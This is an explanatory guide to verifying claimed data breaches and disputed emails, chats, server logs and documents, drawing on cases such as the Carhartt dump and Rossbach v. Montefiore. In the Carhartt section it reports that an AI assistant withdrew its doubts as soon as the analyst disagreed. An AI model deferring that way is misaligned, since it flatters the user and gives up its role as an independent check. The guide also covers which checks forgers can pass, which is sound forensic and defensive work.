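A claim is confirmed when the data matches private records and the company, or a supplier, can trace it to a source system. A strong match is enough to confirm that data got out, even if nobody has found the route. Finding the route still matters because the thief could use it again. ANSSI's *Se protéger des fuites de données* (2025) gives the example of an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords. Confirming a breach doesn't confirm its size. *Charter Data Breach* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the telecoms company Charter verified a breach after ShinyHunters claimed 40 million customer records in May 2026. Have I Been Pwned found 4.9 million unique email addresses. The numbers don't necessarily conflict, since one customer can have several records and some records may have no address.

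"Refuted as to this data" is the right label when the rows match no records that the company or its suppliers hold, including archives and closed accounts, or when they all trace back to someone else's leak. Europcar's comparison supports this label for its sample. The label is limited to "this data" because the seller might post different data the next day.

A claim stays unresolved if the evidence can't distinguish between the remaining explanations. TCS said it had found no credible evidence of a breach, but Gandharv notes that the company confirmed neither the sample's authenticity nor its source. The article's subheading, that TCS "rules out" a breach, is stronger than the company's statement. An unresolved finding should list the evidence that would settle the claim, such as a supplier's logs, and give a date for checking again.

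In the remaining outcome, the data is real but the claimant has misdescribed it. To reach this finding, the investigator must match the data to genuine records and show that a specific part of the story is wrong, such as the number of people, the date or the company that lost the data. The Carhartt case fits because the claimed count was inflated. According to Total Retail's *Carhartt Data Breach Exposes 12.9M Customer Records*, the company had refused a $3.3 million demand and had not publicly confirmed the incident. The finding therefore rests on Hunt's analysis of the files.

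### The hotel's first two days

Suppose the hotel receives the extortion email at 9:00 on a Monday. By 10:00 the security manager has saved the original message, computed a hash of the spreadsheet and started a running log on a service outside the hotel's network. A colleague is exporting the firewall logs, which go back only 30 days. At 11:00 the manager splits the staff into two groups, one to examine the spreadsheet and one to search for signs of a breach. The hotel's lawyers join both groups because a legal notification deadline may already be running.

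By 14:00 the first group has found that 431 of the 500 rows match real guests on email address, date of birth and card digits. The other 69 match nobody. All 431 guests booked through the same travel agency, and the most recent of them first appeared in the hotel's database on 9 March. At 15:00 the hotel asks the agency to preserve its logs and look for exports since that date. A search of forums for the sender's name finds nothing.

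At 17:00, after consulting the police, the hotel sends the extortionist eleven booking references and asks for the surnames. Five belong to agency bookings and five to direct bookings, none of them in the spreadsheet, and the eleventh matches no booking. Meanwhile, the second group has found a 3:00 sign-in from Portugal on a reservation clerk's account. It takes until 21:00 to reach the clerk, who is on holiday there and had checked the rota after a late night.

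The extortionist replies at 7:00 on Tuesday with four correct surnames, all from agency bookings, and says the other files are "still being sorted". The fifth agency guest, whose surname is missing, booked in June. One missing answer is weak evidence, but it suggests that the extortionist's copy was made between March and June. By noon the second group has checked the hotel's database and sign-in logs, which go back 90 days, and found no unusual export.

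At 16:00 the agency calls to report that someone used a former employee's login on 2 April to export 310,000 bookings. The 69 unmatched rows turn out to belong to guests who canceled early, whose details the hotel had deleted but the agency had kept.

By 9:00 on Wednesday the hotel classes the claim as real but misdescribed. Criminals have its guests' data, but it came from the agency, and the evidence supports at most 310,000 bookings, not two million people. The hotel has found no sign of entry into its own systems since August. It can't rule out earlier entry, so it leaves that question open and asks its backup provider whether any older logs survive.

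## Testing whether a leaked dataset is real

The hotel learned a lot from looking up 500 rows, but it could infer little about the other two million because the extortionist had picked the sample. Sometimes the whole dump is available, usually because an extortion group has published it. An analyst can then check a random sample to draw conclusions about the rest, and can look for patterns that wouldn't show up in a small sample.

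### Matching rows to the company's records

Suppose a company is said to have lost 50 million records, and it looks up 100 random rows from the dump in its own records. If 5% of the dump were genuine, each row would have a 95% chance of not matching, and the chance that none of the 100 matched would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Finding no matches is therefore strong evidence that less than 5% of the dump is genuine.

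If none of 100 randomly chosen rows match real customer records, that is strong evidence that most of the dump is fake, but much weaker evidence that all of it is. If 1% of the dump were genuine, a 100-row test would still find no matches 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when none of n random rows match, an analyst can be about 95% confident that the genuine share is below 3/n. For 500 rows that limit is 0.6%, which in a dump listing 50 million customers could still mean 300,000 real ones.

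The rows have to come from the whole dump, because large dumps often consist of many files from different systems, and the first 100 rows of one file may be all genuine or all fake. The calculation doesn't apply to a sample the seller chose. If even that sample contains no match, that counts heavily against the seller, but this is a judgment about how sellers behave, not a statistical result.

A match can also be a coincidence. If 2% of the email addresses that criminals trade belong to guests of the hotel chain, about 2% of rows recycled from unrelated leaks will match its database. Suppose only 90% of genuine rows would match, because the hotel has deleted some accounts and staff have mistyped others. A match is then 45 times as likely if the row is genuine as if it came from an unrelated leak, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

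Fields known only to the company have far higher ratios. An outsider guessing a particular guest's eight-digit number would be right about once in 100 million attempts, so the realistic alternative to a real leak is that the outsider got the number some other way. Stored passwords are useful for the same reason. A well-run site keeps only a hash computed from the password and a random value, and someone who knows a guest's password from an older leak can't reproduce that hash without the random value.

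Multiplying these ratios across rows would be a mistake because the matches are not independent evidence. An old copy of the guest list would make every row match. A hundred matches rule out coincidence much better than one does, but they are no better at ruling out an old leak.

### Checks that outsiders can run

Researchers and journalists can't search the company's database, but they can compare a dump with older leaks. In the Carhartt dump, about 70% of the addresses at free email providers were already in Have I Been Pwned, according to Hunt's AI assistant. Partial overlap is normal for a large customer list because many people's addresses have leaked before, while invented addresses should show almost no overlap.

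Nearly complete overlap with earlier breaches suggests that a dataset was not copied from a company's customer database. In August 2026 someone posted 7.3 million rows, allegedly from Chess.com, with 4.6 million unique email addresses. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Chess.com (2026) Data Breach*, 99% of the addresses had appeared in earlier breaches, which supported the theory that the data came from scraping, the automated collection of information a site displays. A stolen customer database should include some addresses that have never leaked, while someone who runs a list of old addresses through a site's search function will get only addresses from that list. The account details collected this way can still be real.

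Outsiders can also check whether the email addresses in a dump have accounts on the site. Some sites reveal this on their registration or password-reset page, which is how Hunt tested the Justdate file. If none of the addresses tried have accounts, the dump probably came from somewhere else. Finding accounts is weaker evidence, because a site's customers can also appear in another company's leak, and criminals can use the same pages to select addresses that have accounts. Many sites now prevent such lookups by giving the same response whether or not an account exists, which also blocks honest checks.

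### Rows that contradict themselves

The mismatches in the fake Europcar sample of 2024 went beyond towns and postal codes. Maddison reported that many customers with American addresses and phone numbers had foreign email addresses. Genuine customers move house and mistype their postal codes, so a few mismatches prove little, but mismatches in most rows are hard to explain unless a program made the data.

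Europcar cited such mismatches when it blamed ChatGPT, but they don't point to AI in particular. As Hunt objected, fake data need not come from AI. Europcar didn't need to know which tool the seller had used, and AI-detection software would have added little. The data's failure to match Europcar's own database was better evidence.

Checking for contradictions can work even on very small samples. In October 2026 a seller claimed to have 4.2 million records from Times Car, a Japanese car-sharing service. 三村 (2026), in *ハッカーがタイムズカーから窃取した420万件の個人情報を販売と投稿も高確率で虚偽の可能性*, found oddities in the usage dates, membership statuses and station numbers in the 26 sample records, and concluded that the claim was very probably false.

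Earlier that month, another seller had offered what they claimed were 101 million member records from Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. The membership ranks in the data were consistent with the company's published rules, but 三村 (2026), in *ハッカーが楽天会員1億100万件の販売を主張*, still treated the data as unconfirmed. That was right, because a fabricator could have used those rules to invent consistent ranks.

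### The Carhartt count

Tests on individual rows can miss patterns that are obvious across a whole file. ShinyHunters took the Carhartt data from Databricks, a platform companies use to store and analyze data, according to TechRadar's *Carhartt data breach exposed information from 12.9 million user accounts*. Hunt's extraction tool found 24,876,077 unique email addresses in the data. He and his AI assistant then looked at how the values were distributed.

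They began with domains, the part of an email address after the @ sign. A genuine retail list has a huge number of addresses at Gmail, thousands at some large employers, and many small domains with one or a few addresses each. This dump had 10.35 million domains, and 97.6% of them appeared only once. Many domains in a genuine list also appear once, so that percentage is slightly weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems. The stronger evidence is that these single-use domains accounted for about two-fifths of all the addresses, and many were strings of random letters and digits. One record listed a Marina Tucker, born in Benin in 1968, with an address at xgpgHqAu.com.

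In four of the files, the customers' countries of birth were spread almost evenly over 211 countries. Only 407 customers were listed as born in the United States, about as many as in any other country, although Carhartt is an American brand with mostly American customers.

Birth years ran from 1924 to 1992, with 1,050 to 1,194 records for each year. A program that picked each year with equal probability would produce about that much variation. If the data were real, 38% of Carhartt's customers would have been born before 1950, and none would be younger than 33.

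The explanation was in the folder names, which included "samples" and "tpcds_sf1000". TPC-DS is a standard set of invented retail records that engineers use to measure how fast a database runs. The assistant recognized the format within two minutes, but at first assumed that Carhartt had used it to store real customer data. Hunt removed those files and then several smaller groups:

| What Hunt removed | Addresses removed | Addresses left |
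|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 24,876,077 |
| Files of TPC-DS records | 11,569,819 | 13,306,258 |
| Extra copies of staff addresses | 5,736 | 13,300,522 |
| Extra copies from deactivated accounts | 285,808 | 13,014,714 |
| Test accounts at wctest.com | 48,787 | 12,965,927 |
| Test accounts at carharttdonotship.com | 32,514 | 12,933,413 |

The TPC-DS files account for 97% of the reduction. The assistant had reached a similar total, about 13.6 million, with a cruder method that counted only addresses at domains with at least 100 addresses. But that rule would also discard real customers who have their own domains.

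The assistant missed two kinds of duplicate. Microsoft's email service gives each staff mailbox additional addresses, so one employee could appear three times. Carhartt also seems to have put "deactivate-" in front of the addresses of closed accounts. Of 288,982 such addresses, 285,808 also appeared without the prefix. Hunt deleted the prefixed copies of those and removed the prefix from the other 3,174.

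When Hunt asked about remaining patterns, the assistant pointed out the last two domains in the table. It suggested that the accounts at carharttdonotship.com might belong to banned customers, but Hunt noticed that the addresses contained "perftest", evidently short for performance test. Later the assistant gave two reasons to doubt that the data came from Carhartt, but withdrew them as soon as Hunt disagreed. Hunt was probably right, but an assistant that drops its objections so easily isn't an independent check.

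Hunt still thought the breach was real and the invented rows were probably leftover test data. Some of those rows support his conclusion, because an outsider would have had little reason to invent 32,514 test accounts at a domain that makes sense only inside Carhartt's ordering system. Declaring the whole dump fake because of the TPC-DS records would have meant wrongly dismissing nearly 13 million addresses.

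### Planted records

A company can plant markers like these by adding invented customers to its database, each with an email address used nowhere else, and putting different ones in each supplier's copy. If one of these decoys turns up in a dump, the company knows which copy leaked.

Decoys are much more useful with a whole dump than with a sample. If the hotel hid 50 decoys among two million guests, a random sample of 500 rows would include a decoy only about 1% of the time. If a supposedly complete dump contained none, the hotel would have good reason to doubt that it was a complete copy, though a thief may have recognized and deleted the decoys.

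Some of Carhartt's customers had effectively marked their own records by adding a tag to their email address after a plus sign. Many email providers allow this, and it helps users find out who has leaked or sold their address. The cleaned list contained 1,072 addresses with the tag "+carhartt" and about 70 more with misspellings of it. A fabricator could add such tags, but these are consistent with the staff addresses and other internal markers.

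### Working out when someone copied the data

The newest record in a dump sets the earliest possible date for the copy, as it did for the hotel's sample, and changes to existing records can set the latest. If a guest gave the hotel a new address on 20 May and the dump has the old one, somebody probably copied that row before then. A busy database has many such changes every day, so a company with good records of them may narrow the time of the copy to a few hours.

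The date of a breach can change who is under suspicion. Paganini reported that the site Ransomnews had redated the BreachForums data, which became public in December 2026, from November to 11 August. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* dates the breach to December and attributes it to a rival forum. A theft in November or December would suggest an outside intruder, but a copy made on 11 August, the day a new administrator took over, could have come from somebody involved in the handover. If Ransomnews is right, the data should contain no accounts, posts or private messages from after that day, which anyone with a copy can check.

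An earlier BreachForums dump, leaked in January 2026, is easy to confuse with this one because its newest record also dates from 11 August, but in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *BreachForums Database Leak Turns the Tables on Threat Actors* gives 11 August 2025 as the date of the last user registration. The forum's administrator said the leak stemmed from a restoration of the forum in August 2025, according to TechRadar's *Hacking hub BreachForums hit by data breach*. An administrator has an interest in calling a leak old, but the registration dates support the claim.

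File and folder names may contain dates as well. One folder in the Carhartt dump is named "20260801_033207", which looks like 3:32 a.m. on 1 August 2026. ShinyHunters claimed the attack on 13 August, according to OODA Loop's *Carhartt data breach exposes information of 12.9 million accounts*, so the thieves may have exported the data 12 days earlier. This is a useful lead but weak evidence, since anyone can rename a folder. Sellers can also change the dates in the records to make old data look fresh, or delete the newest rows to hide when they took it. The company should compare any date from the dump with its own export logs.

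### Tests against a better generator

TPC-DS gave itself away because it picked birth years and countries evenly. A more advanced generator learns from a real table how often each value occurs and which values occur together, then produces new rows with the same patterns. Companies use such programs to make realistic test data. In a fake dump of this kind, most customers would use Gmail, the postal codes would match the towns and the birth years would form a believable curve. The tests would not all cope equally well:

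| Test | Result against a generator that copies real patterns |
|---|---|
| Match on fields known only to the company | Still works, unless those fields have leaked before |
| Match on email address | Exposes invented addresses; recycled ones match at the coincidence rate |
| Account existence | Exposes invented addresses, if the site reveals which accounts exist |
| Overlap with older leaks | Invented addresses overlap too little, recycled ones often too much |
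| Planted decoys | Still work on a supposedly complete dump |
| Consistency between fields | Mostly fails |
| Domains, birth years and countries | Mostly fail for outsiders |
| Dates in the records | Fail unless the company can compare them with its own records |

The company can strengthen some of the weaker tests by checking the data against facts that the generator had no access to. Public statistics include Americans' ages, but they don't include the six hours one night in February when the company's booking system was down, or the closure of one of its hotels for repairs in May. Bookings made during the outage, or stays at the closed hotel, would show that the dump is fake. This check fails if the generator was trained on an earlier leak of the company's own data, and the company would then have to look up individual guests.

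More realistic fakes make verification harder, especially for people outside the company. Hunt could show, without any help from Carhartt, that millions of the records in the Carhartt dataset were invented. If the fakes had been more realistic, he would have had to rely more on overlap with older leaks, on asking the people listed, or on the company's word.

### When true and false records are mixed

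When a dump mixes real and fabricated data, the company needs to estimate how much is genuine and identify the people affected. The TPC-DS files supplied about 47% of the addresses that Hunt first counted. If Carhartt had looked up 100 random addresses from the full list, it would have expected about 53 to come from the dump's other files, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. That would have implied between 11 and 16 million such addresses. Looking up 10,000 addresses, which a computer can do quickly, would have cut the margin to one point.

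An extortionist can add invented rows to genuine ones to exaggerate the size of a breach, and a company can point to the invented rows to dismiss the genuine ones. Finding fake rows lowers the estimate of how many people are affected, but it doesn't show that the remaining rows are fake.

Some forum dumps include the addresses of people who were not members. The Russian-language hacking forum YouHack had about 107,000 members when its data leaked, but the dump contained 7.2 million email addresses. According to Have I Been Pwned's *YouHack Data Breach*, members had posted the addresses and passwords of other victims. The 711,000 addresses in the December 2026 BreachForums dump also include those of people who appear only in posts and private messages. An employer who finds a worker's address in that dump should check which part it came from before accusing the worker of belonging to a criminal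 forum.

Other people want to contaminate stolen data. *Flood cybercriminals out of the system* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in December that the Japanese artist Sogen Handa had put 600 million AI-generated identities on a deliberately vulnerable website. Handa hopes that thieves will copy them and that buyers will then lose confidence in stolen data. The records include names, birth dates, home addresses, employers and bank account numbers. According to WinFuture's *KI gegen Hacker* (2026), the 600 million figure matches the number of real records reportedly affected by possible leaks at Japanese companies this year.

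The plan may not work. Handa has not published the site's address, according to *日本媒体艺术家用AI生成6亿条假信息 故意建漏洞网站反制数据黑产* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. A photograph of the project shows a live map of attempted attacks, but WinFuture mentions no case of a thief copying the records. WinFuture also points out that criminals can compare stolen data with other databases, which would help them separate the real records from the decoys.

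If the decoys spread, they will also make verification harder. There are nearly five of them for every person in Japan, so some will share a name and birth date with a real customer by chance, and a company that matched only on those two fields would count them as its own customers. Once the decoys have entered older collections of stolen data, finding a record there will no longer be good evidence that the person exists. Handa could publish a list of the decoys so that researchers could filter them out, but criminals could use the list to do the same.

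## Examining disputed emails, messages, logs and documents

A leaked database has millions of rows to test, but a lawsuit or insurance claim may depend on a single email, where statistics are little help. The examiner needs the most complete version of the item, and then a copy or record that the person offering it could not have changed. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) says that investigators must establish that a piece of data exists and also ask how someone could have created, deleted, altered or misread it. The paper deals with data from cars, but this advice applies more widely.

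### Emails

The party contesting an email should request the original message file with its full headers, not a printed or forwarded copy. It should also request the same message from the other side's mailbox, and delivery records from both email providers. A forger can type any headers into a file, but few people can add an entry to a provider's records. If those records cover the right dates and the message appears in neither set, it is probably a fabrication. If the records for those dates have expired, a missing entry is not evidence either way.

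A party that cannot produce the original of a document should explain why. Sidley (2018), a law firm, describes a New York federal case in which a company's president fabricated emails during discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, then deleted the native (original-format) files to hide the fabrication. The court ended the company's lawsuit as a sanction.

Many mail servers also attach a signature under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The server signs on behalf of its email domain. Forensic Focus' *Leveraging DKIM In Email Forensics* explains the basic method. Suppose a company relies on an email from a supplier:

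1. When the supplier sends the email, its server computes a hash of the message body, including any attachments.
2. The server signs that hash and selected headers, such as the sender, subject and date, with the domain's secret key. It puts the signature in a new header, along with the domain's name and a label that identifies the key.
3. The examiner reads the domain and label from that header and looks up the matching public key in DNS, the internet's public directory of domains.
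4. The examiner's software hashes the body again and compares the result with the hash in the header. A mismatch means that the body has changed.
5. The software uses the public key to check the signature. If both checks pass, whoever signed the message had the domain's secret key, and nobody has changed the signed parts since.

The signature header also lists the other headers the server signed, as the technical guide *DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail)* shows. The examiner should read that list, because anyone can change an unlisted header without breaking the signature.

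A valid DKIM signature doesn't identify who wrote an email. *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025) explains that the signature ties a message to a domain, not an individual mailbox. A thief with the account's password could therefore send email with a valid signature. A valid signature is also weak evidence when it favors the party that runs the mail server, because a company that holds its own key can sign a message today and give it last year's date. DKIM is most useful when neither party holds the key. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and readers could check the signatures without trusting WikiLeaks.

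A failed DKIM check is only weak evidence of forgery. Some mailing lists and security filters edit messages in transit, which breaks the signature. Domain owners also replace their keys, commonly every six months according to the online guide *How DKIM Works*. If the new public key has overwritten the old one, a message signed with the old key will fail the check. The examiner can then look for an archived copy of the old key, or ask the recipient's provider whether it recorded the result on delivery.

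A valid DKIM signature can lose its value as evidence if the secret key used to make it is later published. In *DKIM*, the software developer diziet (2023) urges email operators to change their keys regularly and publish the old secret ones to protect privacy. Anyone could then have produced the signature, so it no longer proves that a leaked email is genuine. A stolen key has the same effect, but the theft may go unnoticed. The signature is still good evidence if a dated backup shows that the message existed before the key was published or stolen.

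### Text messages and chats

A screenshot of a chat is easy to fake and has no digital signature to check. On a computer, someone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it. Moderators therefore sometimes ask for a screen recording in which the user refreshes the page during the recording, according to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a study of how online platforms handle reports of abuse. Refreshing the page helps expose edited text, but it doesn't show who wrote the messages. Chat windows often show only a picture and a username, and a fake account can copy both, so the recording should also show the account's unique identifier.

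In a serious dispute, the examiner should ask for the phone itself or a full extraction, which is a copy of the phone's storage that includes the message database. The database holds details that a screenshot lacks, such as each message's internal number and the messages before and after it.

In the warehouse case, the examiner would look for the threats on both the worker's phone and the supervisor's. If both phones have them with matching times, the worker is very unlikely to have invented them alone. If only the worker's phone has them, the supervisor may have deleted his copy, so the examiner should check his backups and the carrier's records. The carrier's records may show when one number texted the other, but usually not what the text said. They don't list individual messages sent through apps such as WhatsApp.

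Comparing phones is less conclusive for group chats. Gegenhuber, Grefner and colleagues (2026) tested WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema using modified apps in *Send and Pretend*. All four can encrypt a group message separately for each member, so a malicious member can send different text to different people without triggering a warning. In one demonstration, Alice received the real details of a meeting, Bob received a different time and place, and Carol received nothing. Two members' phones can therefore show different messages even if neither owner has altered anything. This explanation is unlikely in an ordinary workplace dispute because the sender needs a modified app, but the examiner should still check a third member's phone before accusing anyone.

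### Anachronisms and *Rossbach v. Montefiore*

An anachronism check looks for details that did not exist on the claimed date or that the device could not have produced. The harassment suit *Rossbach v. Montefiore* is a well-known example. The plaintiff, a nurse dismissed by a New York hospital in January 2018, relied mainly on an image that appeared to show three sexually suggestive texts from her supervisor.

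She said she had received the texts in 2017 on an iPhone 5, and that its screen was too damaged for her to take a screenshot. Instead, she had photographed it with her new iPhone X. Her side supplied the image as a PDF in May 2020. The hospital asked for the original file only after her deposition that October, and received a JPEG that its forensic expert could test. Judge Cote (2021), in *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, found clear and convincing evidence that she had fabricated the image:

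| The nurse's account | What did not fit |
|---|---|
| The iPhone 5 had severe cracks and an "ink bleed" | The image shows neither |
| She photographed the screen with an iPhone X | The file lacks the metadata of an iPhone X photograph, and its colors indicate that it isn't a photograph at all |
| The iPhone 5 displayed the texts | The "heart eyes" emoji has a design from iOS 13 or later, but an iPhone 5 can't run anything newer than iOS 10 |
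| The image shows the iPhone's message app | The app would show only the supervisor's first name, not his full name, and would label the empty text box |

The emoji is especially strong evidence because its design depends on the software of the phone displaying it, so the supervisor's phone is irrelevant. Apple released iOS 13 in September 2019, almost two years after the alleged texts, so no iPhone could have displayed that design in 2017. The missing metadata would have been weaker evidence by itself, since many apps remove it when people share a photo.

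The nurse's expert pointed out that a user can change an iPhone's appearance through its settings or by "jailbreaking" it, which removes Apple's restrictions. But he didn't testify that either could produce these anomalies. He also hadn't examined the phone or asked her whether she had jailbroken it.

After the hospital challenged the image, the nurse said that the screen had been flickering, not cracked, and that she had steadied it with a finger, but the image shows no finger. Judge Cote dismissed the case and ordered the nurse, her lawyer and his firm to pay costs, later set at $157,026.27. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, according to Justia's *Rossbach et al. v. Montefiore Medical Center et al* (2023), but set aside the order against the lawyer and his firm because Judge Cote had not expressly found that he acted in bad faith.

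Berman, writing for the e-discovery group EDRM, saw the same pattern in *Mendones*, where the phone listed in the metadata was too old to support the plaintiff's explanation. A forger who uses the right phone and software will avoid such mistakes.

### Server logs

An administrator can usually edit a server's log, though tamper-evident logging exposes later changes. The examiner should therefore request the complete log for several days before and after the event, rather than selected lines.

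Many systems number their log entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap and an inserted one needs a number already in use. Windows also records a successful login as event 4624 and gives the session a number, which should reappear when the user logs out.

Computer clocks also run slightly fast or slow until software corrects them. If a server's clock is 40 seconds ahead all week but the disputed log lines show exactly the right time, somebody may have written them elsewhere. A routine clock correction could also explain the difference, but it would affect the neighboring lines too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on detecting intrusions, warns against relying on timestamps alone.

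Recent research suggests that AI can already produce convincing individual log entries but has more trouble with whole logs. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to produce two sets of 385 log messages for *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*. The entries were usable individually but didn't form sequences across addresses, ports and times. Some didn't make sense even alone. One lists a web page as the file accessed, but its command changes the permissions on a different file.

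*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) used a model to turn reports of 90 real incidents into detailed plans, then write a program to simulate each one. The resulting logs averaged 56,000 lines. Individual lines resembled those in real logs from 14 systems in length and in the variety of their values. But the simulated logs contained fewer kinds of message, the kinds were more evenly distributed, and each message was harder to predict from the one before. The researchers attribute these differences to simulating only the part of each system involved in the incident, so a forger could probably reduce them. An examiner who has undisputed logs from the same server can compare them with the disputed logs in a similar way.

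Realism improves further when AI agents do work on a computer. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had agents play the staff of 20-person organizations for a simulated month while software recorded their activity. Five experts rated samples of these logs 4.20 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.25 for logs of real people and 1.78 for an older synthetic set. The real logs came from a student competition and had details masked, which may have lowered their score. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tackles contradictions between records by letting a rule-based program decide what happened and using AI only to write the text. None of these teams set out to fool a forensic examiner, but their results suggest that internal consistency is becoming weaker evidence that a log is genuine.

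Agreement with a system outside the forger's control is much harder to fake. In another invented case, an accounting firm sues its former IT contractor, claiming he logged in at 2:14 a.m. on Sunday 17 May and deleted 1,140 backup files. In the firm's server log, the entries are numbered without gaps, the login comes from the contractor's home internet address, the session number matches from login to logout, and the deletions follow at a plausible speed.

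The firm rents the server from a cloud provider, so the examiner obtains the provider's record of the account. A cost-saving rule had switched the server off at 11 p.m. on Saturday and on again at 6 a.m. on Sunday. The provider didn't bill for those seven hours, but the firm's log contains no trace of the shutdown.

A time-zone error could have shifted the log by several hours, so the examiner looks for an event that appears in both records. On that Saturday, as on other nights, the server's nightly upload starts at 10:00:00 p.m. in the log and 10:00:38 p.m. in the provider's record, so the clocks differ by only seconds. The provider's record also shows the 1,140 deletions, but at 9:52 a.m. on Monday and through an administrator's account at the firm.

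The Sunday entries are therefore false, but the records don't show who wrote them or who was using the administrator's account on Monday. The examiner should get the provider's record directly from the provider, because the firm could have edited an exported copy.

### Invoices, statements and contracts

Reading a document on screen is a poor way to spot a forgery. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to create 134 forged PDFs for three fictional loan applicants by changing the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents. Three people with experience of reviewing loans assessed the files without knowing they were forged. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that matched a real edit.

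All 14 involved mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Nobody found an edit by how it looked. Some reviewers thought transactions on savings statements looked cropped, but the genuine statements looked the same.

The researchers had knowingly left these mismatches in. Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 forgeries that contradicted themselves, 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file, and none of the 31 without a mismatch. A real lender might do better, because the reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a package of more than 40 files and weren't asked to contact the banks or employers. The test included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure how often reviewers would raise false alarms. The researchers work for a company that sells fraud-detection products.

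A PDF also contains information that the page doesn't display, such as the name of the program that made it, the fonts and any saved revisions. In *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection*, Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026) examined a falsified sick-leave certificate that displayed one doctor's name but stored another in its underlying text. Their software rated the certificate high risk, but it also rated an unmodified letter moderate risk, mainly because the letter lacked a kind of metadata that many legitimate programs never write.

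Comparing a document with genuine ones from the same issuer reduces false alarms. For instance, an extra revision is normal if the issuer adds a signature after creating the page. In *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026) built a profile of each issuer from its genuine certificates. With these profiles, their software flagged all 300 forgeries by less skilled forgers and none of 60 genuine files. Without them, it flagged every file.

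The software missed all 60 forgeries in which the forger knew the profile and matched it. The other results are also less impressive than they sound. The team invented both issuers, and each technique gave the same outcome every time, so the 300 forgeries amount to five techniques tried on two issuers.

For a contract or letter, the examiner should request the editable original and its version history. A contract dated January whose history begins in June needs an explanation, though someone may have copied old text into a new file. Templates can also reveal anachronisms, as when an invoice dated March has a logo that the supplier adopted in June.

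The best test is usually to ask the issuer or check an independent record. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends comparing a screenshot of a bank transfer with the ledger, and an image of a contract with the signed original. The examiner should find the issuer's contact details independently, because those on a forged invoice may lead to the forger. A bank can confirm that a payment took place, but not that the supplier delivered anything.

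### What a careful forger can and cannot satisfy

Internal checks catch careless forgers, while a careful one will usually need access to somebody else's system:

| Item | Checks a careful forger can satisfy | Checks that need access the forger usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Plausible headers, dates and writing style | The providers' delivery records; a DKIM signature made with another domain's secret key |
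| Text or chat | The right fonts, emoji and screen layout | The other person's phone and backups; the carrier's records |
| Server log | Entry numbers, session numbers and clock drift | The cloud provider's records; logs held by other companies |
| Document | Fonts, metadata and matching account numbers | The issuer's or bank's own records |

The last column depends on who the forger is. A company's mail administrator can sign an email with the company's key, while an outsider can't. If a colleague had sent the threats from the supervisor's unlocked phone, both phones and the carrier's records would still match. The examiner should therefore list the accounts, devices and keys that each party could have used at the time, and look for a record that no party could have changed.

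## What AI-detection tools can and cannot establish

When no independent record survives, a party may turn to an AI detector, a program that looks for signs of AI generation or alteration. Detectors are quick, and some do very well on fakes from generators they can recognize. They do much worse on receipts and invoices, and many fail on output from the newest generators. Even a correct detection shows only that AI made or altered an item, not whether its contents are true.

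### How detectors work

Most current detectors are classifiers. A developer trains a program on many genuine and AI-made images until it can separate them. The program then gives each new image a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the user flags anything above a chosen threshold. The program may have learned quirks of the generators in its training set, which newer generators may not share.

Other methods test for one specific trace. A camera's sensor has tiny flaws that leave a faint, fixed pattern in every photograph. An examiner who has the camera can take new photographs and check whether the disputed one has the same pattern. JPEG compression processes an image in small blocks, and a pasted area may have block marks that don't line up with the rest. Scanners leave slight color errors on printed characters. *Scanned documents forensics* (Gardella, 2025) uses the absence of these errors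 to find characters that someone inserted after the scan.

Physical inconsistencies can help identify fake photographs of places and objects. In a sunlit scene, for example, all the shadows should match a single position of the sun, but a flat invoice has no shadows to check. Voice detectors look for traces of synthesis, but a traditional phone line removes most sound above about 3,400 hertz, including any traces there.

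Text detectors often rely on predictability, because language models tend to choose likely words. People also write predictably, especially in contracts and routine business emails, so detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the company's classifier caught only 26% of AI-written text in a difficult test set. OpenAI withdrew the classifier within six months because of its low accuracy. Lawyers still use such tools, and *'Defense by ChatGPT'* (Cole, 2026) mentions the US Justice Department using a newer one, Pangram.

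### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that an AI company deliberately adds to its generator's output. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Google and OpenAI put a watermark called SynthID in their AI-generated images. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a text watermark for its Claude models, which works through word choice.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates text watermarking with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words have a near-synonym, such as "solid" for "strong". A secret key and the preceding text together determine which alternatives count as matches, and the model favors those. Seven of the eight words match in the watermarked paragraph, compared with four in an unmarked one. Anthropic hasn't published its actual settings.

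If each of eight swappable words had an even chance of matching the watermark's pattern, an unmarked paragraph would still reach seven or more matches about 3.5% of the time. Over ten such paragraphs, 70 matches out of 80 would practically rule out chance. The threatening text in the warehouse case might be a dozen words long, with perhaps two swappable words, and both would match by chance a quarter of the time. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that, according to Anthropic, the mark survives copying and some editing, but detection may not work if the text is short or factual. That rules out using it on many invoices and log entries.

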